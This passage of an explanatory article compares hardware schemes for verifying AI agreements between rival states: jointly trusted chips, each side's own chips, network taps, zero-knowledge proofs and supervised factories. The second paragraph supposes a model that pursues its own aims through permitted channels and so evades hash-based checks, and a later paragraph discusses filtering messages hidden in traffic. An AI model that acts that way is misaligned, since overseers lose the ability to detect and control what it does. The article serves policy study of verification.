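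The same reader's other objection concerns false alarms. Cankaya would use AI programs to judge whether B had used a model for a forbidden purpose, and such programs make mistakes. If A checks 10,000 requests a day and the program wrongly flags one in 1,000, A receives ten false alarms a day and may not notice one real violation among them. Cankaya acknowledges that B could dismiss alarms as malfunctions. He wants the parties to agree on an investigation procedure in advance but has not designed one.

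A and B can avoid part of this problem by choosing rules that a computer can check exactly. They can compare hashes to check whether B is running a model that has passed the agreed test, but deciding whether somebody is using it for a deception campaign takes judgement. If a model pursued its own aims through permitted channels, its traffic would still match every hash, and a jointly trusted chip would not solve that problem either.

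### The two approaches compared

To agree on a joint chip, A and B have to show each other its design. Cankaya's scheme uses separate chips, so they can keep their designs private, but some of B's model weights and customer data have to enter a room that contains A's computers. Only the guards and the simple optical parts keep that data from reaching A.

| | Joint guarding chip | Each side's own chips |
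|---|---|---|
| Can owners add it to existing AI hardware? | Some versions | Yes |
| Lead time | Under two years to design and test one version; several years for features inside the AI chip | Target of weeks or months |
| Cost, as a share of the AI hardware | Aarne and Petrie's example: 5%, or 10% with two guards | Target below 10%, ideally below 1% |
| Main secrets exposed | The guard's design, and the AI chip's if features go inside it | B's weights and data, to a room containing A's computers |
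| Is the published design honest? | Both sides review it | Each side answers for its own design |
| Does the layout implement it? | Both sides need proof, which is an open problem | Each side checks its own |
| Do the chips match the layout? | Sampling and a supervised factory | Each side makes its own |
| Is the device in use one of those chips, and unaltered? | Enclosures and inspectors | Guards, cameras and inspectors |
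| Does anyone else hold its keys? | Both sides supervise provisioning | Each side provisions its own, but the host could try to extract the keys |

Cankaya's scheme makes the first three questions much easier, because each side only has to convince itself. It makes little difference to the fourth, since a rival still houses the equipment. Its lead time and cost are targets, not measurements. For a $120 billion fleet, the cost limits of 1% and 10% would allow $1.2 billion and $12 billion for verification.

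Zero-knowledge proofs could later keep B's data away from A's computers altogether. Cankaya calculates that 100 AI chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeded, A could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. At 17 billion requests a day, almost five million daily violations would still be possible. The proofs also cannot yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, so A would have to accept small differences.

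### Common ground

Both approaches keep the security-critical part small. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be as simple as possible, with an open design that both sides have examined. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making a tap's logic simple enough to inspect physically and leaving complicated checks to a separate cluster. His advice against joint chips applies to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, so it does not rule out a jointly inspected tap.

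Both also depend on guarding the equipment and having more than one source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. These three can start with little preparation and do not require A to trust any chip in B's building, though their effectiveness is uncertain.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers belong to a small community. Baker and Cankaya commented on each other's work. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues shares one author, Aarne, with the flexHEG study and another, Aaron Scher, with *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which, like Cankaya's draft, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

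A and B could use both approaches in turn, beginning with separate devices and human inspectors while their engineers worked on a joint guard. Baker and colleagues suggest that built-in features might become feasible after states start with methods that are closer to ready. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of today's money and expertise should go into a joint chip that might arrive too late for the first agreement.

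### Where to make a joint chip

A factory in a third state could be a compromise if it were neutral in practice. Taiwan would be a difficult choice for an agreement between the United States and China, even though it has the leading chipmaker, because China claims the island and the United States supplies it with weapons. Either rival could also try to bribe the factory's staff.

Aarne and Petrie propose strict supervision to reduce this risk. Representatives of each bloc and cameras would monitor the factory at all times, and investigators would look for connections between the staff and intelligence agencies. Where possible, software would prevent the machines from making any other design without permission from an international body. Finished guards would go to randomly chosen test centres that the manufacturer does not run. These measures make tampering harder, but A and B would also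 have to trust the software that controls the machines.

Chips made with an older production process would be easier to inspect, since Puschner's team missed planted changes only in the newest chip it tested. Harack and colleagues say that devices outside the AI chip generally do not need the most advanced manufacturing, and they suggest producing them cooperatively in older factories. An older process would suit a tap, a guard or a device that compares results, but not a competitive AI processor.

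In parallel production, A and B make the chip from the same RTL, each at a factory it trusts, and the device compares the two chips' outputs. Neither side would have to accept the other's factory, but the chips would share any flaw in the RTL. To trust both chips, A and B would also have to inspect two layouts. This is close to Cankaya's scheme, except that the two sides share a design.

For small parts, parallel production in older factories seems most practical, because each side could check its own chips more easily and neither would need a neutral country. For a leading-edge AI processor, none of the three options is convincing yet, because A and B would have to accept a factory they cannot fully supervise and chips they cannot fully inspect.

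### Funding, prototypes and governments

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funding body, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's study. RAND funded Baker and colleagues' work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Baker's team names government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American defence research agency, as possible funders of the next stage.

The most mature parts come from other industries. The company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 American telecommunications providers use taps for lawful interception. But the operators of those taps do not suspect the manufacturer of working for an enemy. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to remove messages hidden in the headers and timing of traffic. Cankaya writes that nobody has built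 such a filter with its logic fixed in an FPGA, though he thinks a treaty would probably need one. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing taps and has begun experiments on wiping the memory of AI computers.

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of a complete system of either kind. Cankaya says experts should attack his design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues want companies and intelligence agencies to attack finished proposals, and suggest a contest run by NIST. Security researchers told them that hardware companies rarely invite leading laboratories to test even existing products.

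Britain's AI Security Institute has come closest to official use. It worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran confidential safety tests with existing enclave technology. The pilot involved a cooperative company and commercial hardware, so it did not test whether rival states would accept the chips.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither step commits them to building verification hardware, and no government is publicly known to have adopted a jointly trusted chip or Cankaya's alternative for use with a rival.
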